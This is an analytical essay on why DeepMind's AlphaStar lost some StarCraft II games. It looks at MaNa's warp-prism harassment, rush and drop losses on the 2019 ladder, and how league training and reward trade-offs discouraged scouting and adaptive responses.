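When a main exploiter fails to beat the main agents, the agents may have no weakness to find, or the exploiter may have searched too briefly or too close to human play. Success is much more informative because it proves that a weakness exists. It also adds an example of that weakness to the pool.

Training would still leave gaps even if the pool contained every sensible strategy. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a general method, related to league training, that trains new agents against mixtures of earlier ones. It points out that an agent trained only against equilibrium strategies can't be expected to generalise to parts of the game that those strategies never reach. Bad strategies can still reach those parts. For example, strong agents may stop using an attack because it loses to any competent defence.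 An agent trained against them may then play poorly in the positions that arise from the attack, which makes the attack effective against it.

AlphaStar's main agents did generalise to some extent, improving during training even against test opponents outside the league. How far such generalisation goes has to be tested, and it can be quite limited. In one two-player comparison in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), league training was one of the methods that made policies more robust, yet a new agent trained against the fixed league-trained policy still succeeded 94% of the time.

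## Harassment: the loss to MaNa and its repetition in online play

AlphaStar first lost in public on 24 January 2019, during the livestream that revealed its ten December wins. MaNa beat the camera prototype in a single live game, largely because a transport with two ground units kept AlphaStar's whole army busy. Several players later beat AlphaStar Final in similar ways on the online ladder.

### The game of 24 January

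Both sides played Protoss on the same map as in December. AlphaStar began well by raiding MaNa's workers with Oracles. In a comment under Team Liquid's report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a viewer who had gone through the replay said AlphaStar had more or less won by then. Even after MaNa raided back, AlphaStar had the higher income and the more valuable army. That army, mostly Stalkers (basic Protoss walkers that can shoot ground and air targets), set off across the map to attack.

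MaNa then flew a few units into the middle of AlphaStar's base. Viewers on Team Liquid's forum identified them as a warp prism, a flying transport, carrying two Immortals, heavy walkers that are very effective against Stalkers. Shamus Young, a game developer who described the game in a column for The Escapist, doesn't name the units, but he thought they would have done some damage and were no serious threat. AlphaStar nevertheless marched its entire army home. As soon as the army arrived, MaNa flew his units away. The army set off again, MaNa came back, and the army turned round again.

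MaNa mostly gained time. While AlphaStar's Stalkers walked back and forth, he built an army with many more Immortals, and AlphaStar kept making basic units. He then attacked near AlphaStar's second base. The viewer who had thought AlphaStar was winning now found it very indecisive, and it lost the game.

Liu points out that MaNa had also placed an Observer, a small invisible flying scout, in AlphaStar's base, where it showed him the size of the army and the available technology. It presumably also showed him when the army left. AlphaStar did nothing about the Observer. An Observer does no damage and hurts AlphaStar only by helping its opponent make better decisions minutes later, a connection that is hard to learn from wins and losses.

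### What a sound response would have been

According to Young, AlphaStar could have left a few units at home, built fixed defences, built one or two flying units to kill the transport, or ignored the raid and carried on with its attack.

The best answer to the harassment seems to be flying units such as the Phoenix, a fast Protoss fighter that shoots at other flyers. Even one could have destroyed the prism or chased it away, which would have stranded the Immortals. AlphaStar already had the building it needed, since Phoenixes and Oracles come from the same one. But according to the viewer on Team Liquid's site, it queued another Oracle during the harassment. A commenter on Korzekwa's article adds that it followed the prism with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units.

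Leaving a few Stalkers behind would have taken fewer resources, though two Immortals could probably have beaten a small group without fixed defences to help it. AlphaStar could also have used its army better when it returned home. When the prism was in a corner of the base, AlphaStar kept its Stalkers together instead of splitting them to cut off the prism's escape.

Ignoring the raid was riskier, because the Immortals would have kept destroying AlphaStar's base while its army fought MaNa's defenders, and it isn't certain who would have won. But AlphaStar had the larger army when the raids began, and each trip home gave MaNa time to catch up, so attacking at once was probably better than repeatedly setting out and turning back.

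### Was it the camera or the short training?

The prototype was the first version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and the first to lose to a professional, so many people blamed the camera. DeepMind had trained two new agents against the existing league, one with the camera and one with the raw interface, and rated the camera agent almost as strong. A poster on Team Liquid's forum put the difference at about 200 points. Under the ladder's rating formula, the raw agent would then beat the camera agent in about 64% of games. A handicap of that size wouldn't make an opponent that had won five games in a row likely to lose.

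However, DeepMind measured this on an internal leaderboard, against other AlphaStar agents. If none of them harassed as MaNa did, an agent that couldn't cope with such raids would have kept its high rating.

Korzekwa thinks the camera was one of the two main causes. The prototype seemed to him less likely than the earlier agents to split its forces, and less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. This makes sense if it had to remember whatever was off screen. In one of the December games, an agent that could see the whole map had beaten MaNa's Immortals by controlling Stalkers in three places at once. The prototype had the same kind of army against the same kind of opponent, but kept it in a single group.

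The prototype noticed the raids, since its army came home each time. The camera could explain why it brought the whole army, because a player who splits an army has two places to watch. The camera does not explain well why the prototype built another Oracle instead of a Phoenix. TLO, who had watched the replays of all ten December games, said that the agents often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid. If the December agents did this too, the habit began before the camera was introduced.

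Korzekwa thinks the other main cause was that the prototype had trained for only seven days. He compares it to the agents that played TLO, which had trained for about as long and lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because the prototype trained against a league that had already developed for two weeks and so had much better opponents from the start. DeepMind rated the prototype above 7,000, and its chart puts the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000, so by the league's own measure the prototype had caught up. Longer training might still have helped, but only if it had included opponents that harassed in this way.

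### What MaNa had learned, and what the December format had prevented

MaNa had five weeks between his five losses and the live game. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reproduces a Twitter post from the day of the livestream in which TLO defended MaNa, writing that it was very difficult to play an opponent so unlike a human without previous experience of it. MaNa said that his lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage. In December he had seen many production buildings and little advanced technology, feared an immediate all-out attack, and spent too much on defence. By January he knew that the agents kept a strong economy behind their attacks and were slow to move on to better units. He had also copied their habit of building more workers than professionals normally do.

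Such knowledge had been less useful in December, when each game was against a new agent. DeepMind drew the agents without replacement from the league's equilibrium mixture, and a mixture of strategies can be hard to exploit even if each strategy in it is easy to exploit.

The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young's column from the week before, reports that the professionals often spotted a weakness during a game but couldn't exploit it in time. Human matches usually run to three or five games, so players can use what they learn about each other. The December score is therefore weak evidence of how any single agent would have done in a series.

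The live game was also MaNa's first against that agent, so the change of agents can't by itself explain why he lost in December and won in January. But repeated harassment let him learn how the agent behaved within one game, much as he might have over a series. The first flight showed him how the army would react, and he could then repeat the flight at little risk.

### A response that never changed

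Young blames the loss on AlphaStar's inability to learn during a game. He compares AlphaStar to a computer opponent in *Unreal Tournament*, a 1999 shooting game, that beat him easily in the open but kept running down the same corridor into his rockets.

AlphaStar's weights don't change while it plays, so in that sense he is right. But its policy depends on everything that has happened in the game. A network with fixed weights can respond to the third raid differently from the first, for instance by building a Phoenix, if that helped it win games in training. To learn this, an agent needs opponents who raid, escape and come back several times, and it must occasionally try the better response. The prototype's training evidently didn't teach it to change its plan this way.

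Other agents in the league seem to have learned better responses. A commenter under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* noticed that in the December games AlphaStar used Phoenixes against a warp prism and left a Stalker among its workers to protect them. The agents had separate networks, and DeepMind gave some of them extra incentives to build particular units, so one agent could be well prepared for a raid that another handled badly.

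These explanations are compatible. The camera may have made it harder to split the army, while gaps in training left the prototype without another plan, and MaNa's experience helped him recognise the opportunity. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said MaNa seemed to have found a weakness, but it was hard to tell whether it came from the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents.

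A single result can't show whether the camera interface caused the loss. If the camera made no difference and MaNa was going to win exactly one of his six games, the chance that it would be the camera game is one in six, which is too high to rule out coincidence. How he won is better evidence, because it shows that a small force could repeatedly draw this agent's whole army home from a promising attack. It doesn't show that the same raids would usually beat the prototype, or that the December agents would have reacted in the same way. To find out, someone would have to try the raids many times against the same agents, with both interfaces.

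### Harassment against AlphaStar Final

The 2019 ladder games show whether the problem persisted in a better-trained agent, although they are not that experiment. Korzekwa looked at games from that summer in which players believed they had faced AlphaStar. He saw it crowd its units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, and keep to a plan that wasn't working. He thought these flaws resembled the one MaNa had exploited.

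Among the 90 games of AlphaStar Final that Liu describes, the closest parallels to the loss to MaNa are losses by the Zerg agent. In its game 24, a Protoss player from the Master league used the same force as MaNa, one warp prism and two Immortals. Liu writes that these units drew AlphaStar's army away for a long time in the middle of the game. The opponent had already damaged AlphaStar's economy with an early cannon attack, so the raids were not the only cause of the loss.

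Game 22, against a Grandmaster, is a clearer example. Liu thought the opponent, also Protoss, had played the early game badly, but the opponent then used a prism to occupy AlphaStar's army for a long time and won the last battle. Liu compares this to MaNa's strategy. In one table he writes that the prism carried two Archons, and in another he mentions Dark Templars. Both could be right, since two Dark Templars can merge into an Archon.

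In game 26, a Terran from the Master league repeatedly dropped soldiers in several places at once. Liu says this constrained AlphaStar throughout the game, which ended in a base trade, in which each side attacks the other's base instead of defending its own. In what appears to be the same game, he gives AlphaStar's population as 135 against the opponent's 38. Despite having far fewer units, the opponent destroyed buildings faster and kept some of their own out of AlphaStar's reach. AlphaStar's soldiers wandered around the map without finding them, and AlphaStar put up no hidden building of its own, which would have kept it in the game.

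Liu's conclusion that AlphaStar had not learned the rule for winning goes too far. Every win in its training ended with the opponent either giving up or losing all their buildings, so the agent had plenty of reason to destroy buildings. It may rarely have met an opponent who had almost no army left but still had buildings to hide. Terran opponents are especially hard to finish off, because they can fly many of their buildings out of reach of ground troops.

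In game 28, AlphaStar was close to winning when a Terran Grandmaster began raiding it with a Battlecruiser, a large warship that can jump to a distant part of the map. The ship killed many workers and Overlords, the flying creatures that a Zerg player needs to support a larger army. As the opponent added more Battlecruisers, AlphaStar lost its lead. Near the end, it sent its unarmed Overlords straight at the ships.

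Human players lose to raids and drops too. These opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, so they were probably using ordinary tactics rather than copying MaNa. Games 22 and 24 are unusual because the same small force kept AlphaStar's army occupied for so long. AlphaStar Final had trained for 44 days in a league with exploiters, so the prototype's seven days of training can't fully explain the weakness. The games provide less evidence about the camera's role, since Final also had to use one.

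The later agent still had trouble attending to several places at once. TLO observed that it did not always catch everything when he multitasked, which fits game 26 in particular. Oriol Vinyals, who led the research with Silver, told Rock Paper Shotgun that he was interested in how the agent decides where to point its camera. For example, he wanted it to recognise when it couldn't control some units well and should move them to safety until it could return to them. Drops on several fronts force a player to make this kind of choice.

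### Skill at harassment and skill against it

AlphaStar was itself very good at harassment. The Protoss agent opened with Adepts, light walkers that kill workers quickly, followed by Oracles in 27 of its 30 games. It killed ten workers within three minutes in game 9, after which the opponent quit, and 20 to 30 in game 13. In game 10, the opponent took strict precautions and still lost 20. Liu remarks that the agent would apparently sacrifice the raiders as long as they killed enough workers. The agent could also give an Oracle a list of targets instantly, which a human can't do with a mouse.

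The Terran agent used Hellions (fast buggies with flamethrowers) or Banshees (raiding aircraft that can turn invisible) in 28 of its 30 games. In game 12, four Hellions killed all of a Protoss player's workers.

Raiding and stopping a raid require different decisions, so an agent that learns one doesn't automatically learn the other. League training should still give agents some practice at both, because whenever one agent raids, its opponent has to defend. The Zerg agent trained against Protoss and Terran agents, among others. If those agents mostly raided as they did on the ladder, the Zerg agent should have become good at stopping Adepts, Oracles, Hellions and Banshees, but not necessarily anything else.

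Liu's descriptions of AlphaStar's 30 ladder games fit this fairly well. The table leaves out games 2 and 13, in which it resisted raids by units Liu doesn't name.

| Raiders | Zerg games in which the raids did little | Zerg games in which they did serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adepts or Dark Templars | 6, 8, 16 | None |
| Hellions or Banshees | 4, 14 | 11 |
| Zerglings or Banelings (small Zerg ground units) | 5, 12 | None |
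| Units dropped from transports | 8 | 17, 22, 24, 26 |
| Battlecruisers | 4 | 28 |

AlphaStar won every game in the middle column. It also won game 17, in which drops hurt it. Liu blames the failed drop in game 8 on the opponent's poor execution.

The agent coped with most of the raids that its Protoss and Terran training partners favoured, but did worse against transports and Battlecruisers. Unfamiliarity may explain this, but nobody has published how often league members raided with those units. A simpler explanation is that raiders that can fly or jump away are harder to catch than raiders on foot, for human defenders too. There are too few games, most described in only a sentence or two, to tell how much each explanation contributes.

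Practicing against a raid did not always enable AlphaStar to stop it either. In game 29 of the Protoss agent, AlphaStar was already under pressure from a cannon rush when its opponent sent in two Oracles, the unit AlphaStar had used to raid nearly everyone else. The Oracles killed all of AlphaStar's workers.

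## Early rushes in AlphaStar's online games

The cannon rush in that last game was one of many early attacks AlphaStar faced online. Opponents rushed it in about 21 of the 90 games that Liu describes, and it lost 14 of those 21, nearly half of all its losses.

### A race between economy and attack

A rush is an attack in the few minutes when an opponent who has invested in workers and a second base has almost nothing to fight with. The rusher gives up income to attack this early, so the attack has to do enough damage in that time to make up for it.

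Small errors matter a lot at this stage because both players have so little. Losing six of twelve workers halves a player's income, while losing six of sixty later in the game reduces it by a tenth. The dead workers would also have gathered minerals for new ones, so the gap keeps growing. Defending with workers lowers income too, since they gather nothing while they fight. The defender has to send enough workers to stop the attack, but sending too many for too long leaves them behind even if the attack fails.

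The rusher also takes a risk. Nebu's *Game Guide* on Blizzard's website calls a Protoss rush with two production buildings near the enemy base a common but risky "all-in" tactic. A player who goes all-in has no good way to continue if the attack fails.

Opening greedily can therefore be a sensible gamble. Suppose a greedy opening wins 70% of games against opponents who don't rush and 20% against those who do, while a cautious one wins 60% against both. The greedy opening wins more games overall if fewer than one in five opponents rush. If rushes are rarer than that in training, an agent that learns to win as often as possible will learn to open greedily and will lose most of its games against opponents who rush.

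*Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) describes LastOrder, a bot for the original StarCraft that adapted to its training opponents. It learned to start with defensive buildings and soldiers against Skynet, a bot that rushes, and to build several bases quickly against Ximp, which doesn't harass its opponent early on.

AlphaStar's Zerg agent built an early second base in all 30 of its online games, and opponents rushed it in nine of them. If rushes were much rarer in the training league, training would have led the agent to favor its economy over early defense more than was wise on the ladder. Nobody has published how common rushes were in the league.

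### The rushes AlphaStar faced

Liu does not count the rushes. The grouping below is an interpretation of his short descriptions, and some games could reasonably fit in a different group.

| Kind of rush | AlphaStar won | AlphaStar lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cannons | Protoss 26; Zerg 23 | Protoss 24, 29; Terran 3; Zerg 15, 20, 24, 30 |
| Barracks or bunkers | Terran 5, 15 | Terran 1, 8, 29; Zerg 11, 25 |
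| Spine crawlers | None | Protoss 8; Zerg 29 |
| Soldiers only | Protoss 19; Terran 17; Zerg 1 | None |

Barracks produce the basic Terran soldiers, who can shoot from inside bunkers. Spine crawlers are Zerg buildings that strike ground units within reach.

Liu doesn't report how long the games lasted, but the number of actions AlphaStar took is a rough guide. In seven of the 14 losses, it took at most three quarters of the average number of actions for its race, so these games probably ended soon after the rush. AlphaStar took the fewest actions of any game Liu lists in Protoss game 24, which it lost to cannons after 296 actions. The Protoss agent averaged 969.

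Zerg game 29 was almost as short. AlphaStar built its second base without scouting, and a Zerg Grandmaster attacked with six Zerglings and six workers. The workers built spine crawlers inside AlphaStar's base. In Protoss game 8, another Zerg Grandmaster won with spine crawlers. AlphaStar had some warning, because it saw that the opponent had no second base and that three workers were leaving the main one, but it did not prepare. In Terran game 1, the opponent hid two barracks nearby. AlphaStar looked for hidden buildings but missed them.

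The other short losses, Protoss game 29 and Zerg games 20 and 30, were to cannons. In game 30, the opponent built cannons at AlphaStar's second base. AlphaStar's workers ran around and many died.

In the remaining seven losses, AlphaStar survived the first attack but fell behind, or at least had trouble expanding. In Terran game 29, it found the hidden barracks, but Reapers, light soldiers who can jump up cliffs, delayed its second base. AlphaStar then tried to set up a base in a remote spot, but the opponent discovered it and killed the workers on their way there. Reapers from a hidden barracks also held AlphaStar back in Terran game 8. In Zerg game 25, AlphaStar lost two bases to bunkers.

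Rushes only partly explain some of these losses. In Terran game 3, AlphaStar repelled the cannon rush but couldn't build a second base for a long time. Its Protoss opponent won the final battle with what Liu calls very beautiful Psionic Storms, a spell that damages every unit in an area. In Zerg game 15, cannons blockaded AlphaStar's second base, but an ordinary army of Stalkers and Immortals finished the game. Zerg game 11 began with a damaging attack from a hidden barracks, and AlphaStar then defended badly against invisible Banshees. The warp prism raids contributed to the loss in Zerg game 24.

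AlphaStar recovered from some successful rushes. In Zerg game 23, cannons destroyed its second base, but it had already built two more elsewhere, and the opponent was slow to expand. In Terran game 15, a worker spotted enemy barracks near one of AlphaStar's future base sites, and AlphaStar immediately built a bunker. The attackers still gained an advantage, but AlphaStar held on with the help of its workers and won with Banshees.

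AlphaStar won all three games in which Liu mentions only soldiers, and lost 14 of the 18 in which the opponent put buildings near AlphaStar's bases or appears to have done so. AlphaStar's precise control of its units may explain the difference. Soldiers can be outmanoeuvred. In Terran game 17, for example, AlphaStar saved its workers from a rush of Roaches, sturdy Zerg ground units, while its own marines killed many of the opponent's workers. A cannon doesn't move, so the defender mainly has to decide how soon to attack it and with how many workers. But there were only three soldier-only games, and two of the opponents in them were Masters rather than Grandmasters.

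### How the record compares with the other games

| Opponents | Games with a rush | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 1–9 | 22–10 |
| Masters | 6–4 | 32–3 |
| Unranked players | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| Total | 7–14 | 54–15 |

AlphaStar won 33% of the games in which its opponent rushed, 78% of the others, and 68% overall. Stronger opponents don't seem to explain the gap, since Grandmasters played just under half of the games in both groups and AlphaStar did worse against rushes within each league. But each league covers a wide range of strength, so the Grandmasters who rushed may have been better than those who didn't.

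If rushing made no difference to the result, ten games picked at random from the 42 against Grandmasters would include one or none of AlphaStar's 23 wins about once in 660 tries. This assumes that Liu was equally likely to mention a rush whether AlphaStar won or lost, which is doubtful. He usually wrote a sentence or two about what decided the game, and a rush that failed early might not have seemed worth mentioning. For the difference to disappear, he would have to have left out a rush in about 22 of the 54 wins in the right-hand column. That seems too many, but a handful is quite possible, so the true difference is probably smaller than the table suggests.

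AlphaStar's win rate against rushes also depends on which games count as rushes. Without the five most doubtful losses (Terran 3 and 8, and Zerg 11, 15 and 24), its record is 7–9, or 44%. Keeping those losses and adding four early attacks by Zerg players that the table leaves out (Protoss 14 and 28, and Terran 4 and 28) makes the record 9–16, or 36%, since AlphaStar won two of the four. Both rates are well below its win rate in the other games.

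Human players lose to rushes too, and Liu gives no comparison with humans of the same rating. A player who rushed in every game would rise or fall on the ladder until they won about half the time. Grandmasters who rushed AlphaStar won nine of the ten games, which suggests that it was worse at stopping rushes than its rating implies. Ten games are too few to establish this, particularly if some of those opponents had higher ratings than AlphaStar.

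Many of the other losses need no special explanation, because the opponents played better over the whole game. In Terran game 30, against the player Liu calls the world's best, all of AlphaStar's sneak attacks failed, its transports died one after another, and it lost the final battle to an army of Zerglings and Ultralisks, the largest Zerg ground units. The Zerg opponent in Terran game 9, whom Liu thought was a very good Grandmaster, also stopped every raid. In Terran game 24, a patient Protoss player retreated before AlphaStar's advance, cut off its reinforcements and attacked the main army from two sides.

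### How a cannon rush works

Cannons need power from a pylon, a cheap Protoss building, so a cannon rusher sends a worker to build a pylon near the enemy base and then a cannon next to it. The cannon can't shoot until it is complete, which gives the defender a short time to destroy it with workers. A finished cannon can kill workers that come close and protect further cannons while they are being built.

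Whether the workers succeed depends on how many of them can hit the same building, so dividing them can easily lose a fight they would have won together. As an invented example, suppose the cannon takes 25 seconds to complete and one worker would need 100 seconds to destroy it. Four workers attacking together would destroy it just in time. Six would need about 17 seconds, but if three of them attacked a pylon instead, the other three would need about 33 seconds and the cannon would be finished first.

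Experienced rushers make this harder by using the pylons as a wall. A player's guide on Team Liquid's forum, *the art of cannon rushing*, calls the arrangement a "fortress". Usually three pylons, together with cliffs or existing buildings, enclose a space that enemy workers can't enter. The attacker builds the cannon inside, where the wall protects both the cannon and the worker building it and keeps defenders from blocking the spot. According to the guide, the attacker should save 300 minerals before starting, enough for all three pylons, and first close the side the defenders will come from.

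The guide's author, who admits to not being a very good player, thinks a Zerg defender has little chance of stopping the rush once the wall is closed. Zerg players need to keep it from closing, for instance by following the enemy worker or occupying the space with their own workers. A worker that follows closely enough may end up inside the wall, where it can kill the builder. A wall close to a Protoss player's main base is weaker because nearby workers can often destroy a pylon in time.

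The cannon rush works best against a Zerg player who builds a second base before the structure that lets them make Zerglings. *PartinG's "Adios Amigo" Cannon Rush (vs. Zerg)*, a page in the players' encyclopedia Liquipedia, describes a build that includes a full wall around the first cannon and that players should abandon if the Zerg player opens in any other way. AlphaStar's Zerg agent built an early second base every time, although Liu does not list its buildings in enough detail to show whether the base always came before the structure for Zerglings. The agent won one of its five games against cannons.

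AlphaStar's Protoss agent had some ability to defend against cannon rushes. In game 26, it stopped a rush by a Master who got the details wrong, then won with its usual raids. In game 24, a Grandmaster blocked the way with three pylons and built a cannon behind them, and AlphaStar lost its workers.

In his main text, Liu describes a similar loss but assigns it to game 29. The opponent placed two pylons in a narrow space and one cannon inside them. AlphaStar's workers attacked both the pylons and the unfinished cannon, but the workers were separated and failed to destroy the cannon. His tables also list a cannon rush in game 29 but don't describe the pylons. Most likely, two Grandmasters used the same trick with different numbers of pylons, though Liu may instead have confused the two replays.

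### Never met, rarely met or a new variant

An agent can be unprepared for a strategy because it never encountered the strategy in training, encountered it too rarely to learn a good defence, or learned a defence that works only against certain versions of it. More practice against the same opponents would help in the second case but not necessarily in the others.

Cannon rushes in general were already part of AlphaStar's training. Human players used them in the recorded games, and Vinyals and colleagues included a cannon rush among the strategies for their test opponents. They were also common for a time in the December 2018 league. The win in Protoss game 26 suggests that the agent had learned a defence from the recordings or the league.

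Liu suspects that the Zerg agent had too little training against cannon rushes. This is plausible because each race had its own network, so the Zerg agent could not use what the Protoss agent had learned. But his evidence is that the agent lost, and it might have lost even with more training because its early second base is vulnerable to them. To show that cannon rushes were rare in training, one would need to know how often the Zerg agent faced them in the league.

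The losses to spine crawlers are even harder to classify. In Protoss game 8, AlphaStar showed no apparent reaction to the three approaching workers. An agent that had never encountered the attack might behave this way, but one that had encountered it a few times and learned nothing useful would look the same on a replay.

The Protoss games against cannons are the best evidence that a variant of a familiar strategy can defeat the agent. The same network, playing the same match-up, beat one version and lost to another, and Liu's account of the workers gives a reason the wall mattered. He describes such tactics as novel, but human players had known about pylon walls for years. *the art of cannon rushing* was written for an older version of StarCraft II, in which players started with fewer workers. The wall may therefore also have appeared in AlphaStar's training games, but too rarely for it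 to learn a defence.

The opponents' skill is another possible explanation. The opponent in game 26 was a Master who made mistakes, while those in games 24 and 29 were Grandmasters who might have won without the wall. Playing the same cannon rush against the same agent many times, and changing only the position of the pylons, could separate the two explanations.

### Agents with known training opponents

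It is often easier to know what a smaller system met in training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (Liu et al., 2019) reports games between a Protoss agent and two human players. The researchers told the humans not to block the entrance to their base with buildings, because no training opponent had done so. The agent beat a novice 5–0 and a player from the Gold league, well below Master, 4–1. Because of the restriction, these games don't show how the agent would have handled blocking, a strategy it had never met.

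In *TSTARBOTS*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018), most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, tested two StarCraft II bots without such a restriction. Both bots played Zerg against Zerg on a single map. TStarBot1 used reinforcement learning to choose among 165 ready-made actions, such as constructing a particular building or attacking a particular area. It trained only against the game's built-in opponents, at six difficulty levels. TStarBot2 followed hand-written rules.

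TStarBot2 did slightly better than TStarBot1 against the built-in opponents, winning 90% of its games at the hardest level, compared with 81% for the stronger version of TStarBot1. Yet when the two bots played each other, TStarBot1 always won. It tended to rush with Zerglings, and TStarBot2 had no adequate defence. The researchers had chosen the layout of TStarBot2's first six spine crawlers partly to survive early rushes, but evidently that was not enough. Because TStarBot2 doesn't learn, this weakness came from a gap in its rules.

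TStarBot1 won two of eleven games against human players from the Platinum and Diamond leagues, which are below Master. Sun and colleagues report that it lost consistently once a player had worked out that it tended to rush. They suggest that the bot had little need to learn other strategies because the built-in opponents use far fewer than humans do. They also suggest that random exploration was unlikely to discover advanced units, which require a long series of buildings first.

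Both tests were informal, and the paper doesn't report how many games the bots played against each other. But the human players, unlike AlphaStar's online opponents, knew they were playing a bot and could use what they had learned about its habits in earlier games.

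## Why AlphaStar scouted little and reacted poorly to what it saw

AlphaStar never looked for some of these rushes, missed at least one when it did look, and did nothing about the warning signs it saw in Protoss game 8. To use information about an opponent, a player has to gather it, infer the opponent's plan, and change their own. AlphaStar had trouble with all three steps, though a replay shows where its units went much more clearly than what it inferred.

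### How often AlphaStar scouted

For each of the 90 games, Liu notes whether the agent scouted.

| Agent | Opponent's race | Games | Scouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Terran or Zerg | 16 | In 15 games |
| Protoss | Protoss | 14 | In no game (one entry is blank) |
| Terran | Terran | 7 | In 5 games, only near its own base |
| Terran | Protoss or Zerg | 23 | In no game |
| Zerg | Any | 30 | In no game, apart from Overlords |

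The Protoss agent scouted in every game against Terran or Zerg except one, in which the opponent quit after a second. It apparently never scouted Protoss opponents, and two of its three losses to them began with cannon rushes.

The Terran agent sent a worker around its own base to look for proxies. Liu notes this in five of seven games, and in all five the opponent had built barracks or bunkers nearby. Liu probably noticed the search only when there was something to find, though the agent may have searched only when something seemed wrong. He calls such searches normal between two Terran players in his comment on game 2, yet his table shows no scouting for that game, so the true count may be higher. He adds that a visit to the opponent's base might have shown the agent what was coming.

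The Zerg agent relied on its Overlords to scout. Overlords fly much more slowly than workers run, so an early rush can arrive before an Overlord has seen anything useful. Human Zerg players also scout with Overlords, but some send a worker as well.

### What AlphaStar may have inferred

AlphaStar could remember what it saw. Its network carries a memory from one step to the next, and enemy buildings it has seen stay on its list of objects after the fog covers them again. It also receives some details that a human must work out, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit.

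Judging a position without seeing the opponent's side is hard. During training, Vinyals and colleagues gave the opponent's observations, as well as the agent's, to the part of the system that estimates the expected result. When they trained an agent without this extra information, its average win rate against a fixed set of opponents was 22% instead of 82%. The policy, which chooses the actions, only ever received what the agent's own units saw.

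In Protoss game 8, the Zerg opponent had not built a second base, the important clue that would make a human suspect an early attack. AlphaStar's own Zerg agent built an early second base in every ladder game. If the Zerg agents in the league mostly did the same, the Protoss agent had few chances to learn that a missing second base can mean an early attack.

Alternatively, AlphaStar may have recognised the danger but not learned how to respond to it. The replay would look the same as if it had missed the danger. Telling the two apart would require examining the network itself, for instance by testing whether the opponent's next buildings can be predicted from the network's memory.

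### Openings that depended on the opponent's race

The Protoss agent built its usual Adepts and Oracles in every game except one that ended immediately and two in which a cannon rush came first. It built a second base before these units in 14 of its 15 full games against Terran or Zerg, but never against Protoss. The race the opponent picked is available to the agent from the start, so deciding when to build the second base required no scouting.

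The Zerg agent was just as uniform. In 28 of 30 games, it built a second base and then Ravagers, long-range units that develop from Roaches. It used Zerglings in the other two, probably by accident in one of them, game 3. In that game, a worker was standing where AlphaStar tried to place the building that unlocks Roaches, so the construction failed. AlphaStar never tried again, and it lost.

Liu calls this play dull and contrasts it with a professional final in which one player used six different tactics in six games. The comparison is a little unfair, because the finalist faced the same opponent each time and had to be unpredictable, while AlphaStar mostly met strangers who didn't know they were playing it. Opening every game the same way also doesn't prove that an agent can't react, because it can change course later.

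The Terran agent did adapt to its opponent. It began with a bunker in five games, all of them among the seven in which its opponent rushed. If the bunkers were unrelated to the rushes, this would happen about once in 6,800 tries. AlphaStar won three of those five games and lost the other two rushed games, in which it began with a second base. In game 15, the agent saw the enemy barracks and immediately built a bunker, so it seems to have scouted, inferred the threat and responded to it. In the other four bunker games, it may have reacted only once the attackers arrived. The Protoss agent reacted similarly in games 5 and 10, building Shield Batteries, which restore the shields of nearby defenders, when the opponent attacked.

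### Plans that had stopped working

AlphaStar was worse at changing its plan later in the game. In Protoss game 28, its Master league opponent made Lurkers, Zerg units that attack from underground and are invisible without a detector. AlphaStar had an Observer, which can detect them, but lost it and never built another, although it had everything it needed. For several minutes, its army repeatedly advanced into the Lurkers and fell back.

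Liu asks whether AlphaStar, after the equivalent of 200 years of play, has learned that it needs a detector against invisible units. AlphaStar did build a first Observer, so it may have learned only to include one in its army, and not to build one in response to Lurkers. The two behaviours look the same until the Observer dies. The game was also unusually long. AlphaStar took 2,553 actions, more than in any other Protoss game Liu lists, so it may have had little practice in such positions. It also couldn't see the attackers clearly, because its interface hides most information about invisible enemies when it has no detector.

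The Terran agent repeated a different mistake. Terran players can't build on creep, the living ground cover that spreads around Zerg buildings. In one game, a Zerg player covered the site of AlphaStar's next base with creep. AlphaStar tried to build a base there at 10:49 and again at 14:30, and twice tried to build a missile turret in between, but the game rejected the orders each time.

In Zerg game 27, AlphaStar had the better position but didn't attack an unranked Terran player who had blocked the entrance to their base with buildings. Liu thinks AlphaStar lacked information about what was inside. An Overlord could have flown over the wall to look. AlphaStar's troops walked around outside instead, and AlphaStar eventually lost.

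*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* includes an example in which AlphaStar's Zerg agent kept making Roaches against Immortals, which easily beat Roaches. In two other examples, the agent changed what it built but chose badly. It built Corruptors, flyers meant mainly for fighting other flyers, against a mostly ground army, and it answered cannons and Immortals with Spore Crawlers, which can't shoot at ground units. Failing to change a plan and changing it badly are different problems, and more scouting alone would fix neither.

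### Why training may not reward scouting

Liu suspects that AlphaStar kept its workers at home to maximise its income. The earlier example of greedy and cautious openings shows how training could lead to this. The greedy opening wins 70% of games without a rush and 20% of games with one, while the cautious opening wins 60% of games in either case. If one opponent in ten rushes, an agent that always opened greedily would win 65% of games. An agent that scouted, recognised every rush and switched to the cautious opening in time would win 69%.

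Suppose also that sending the scout lowers the agent's win rate by two percentage points.

| Agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Doesn't scout, always opens greedily | 65% |
| Scouts, ignores what it sees | 63% |
| Scouts, responds correctly to half the rushes | 65% |
| Scouts, responds correctly to every rush | 67% |

Scouting helps only if the agent already responds correctly to what it sees more than half the time. Until it does, training pushes it to stop scouting, and an agent that doesn't scout can't practise the response. This is the same difficulty as with flying units. If one opponent in 25 rushes, even a perfect response gains only 1.6 points, which is less than the agent loses by sending a scout.

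AlphaStar's training began with human games, so it didn't have to discover scouting from scratch. But it could have kept the human habit of sending a scout without learning how humans use what the scout sees, an explanation consistent with Protoss game 8.

AlphaStar could also win without knowing much about its opponent. It made more workers than professionals do, which may have helped offset losses from raids it did not foresee. Its precise unit control let it win battles even when its army was not the best choice. As Liu argues, an agent that wins this way has little need to use information about its opponent.

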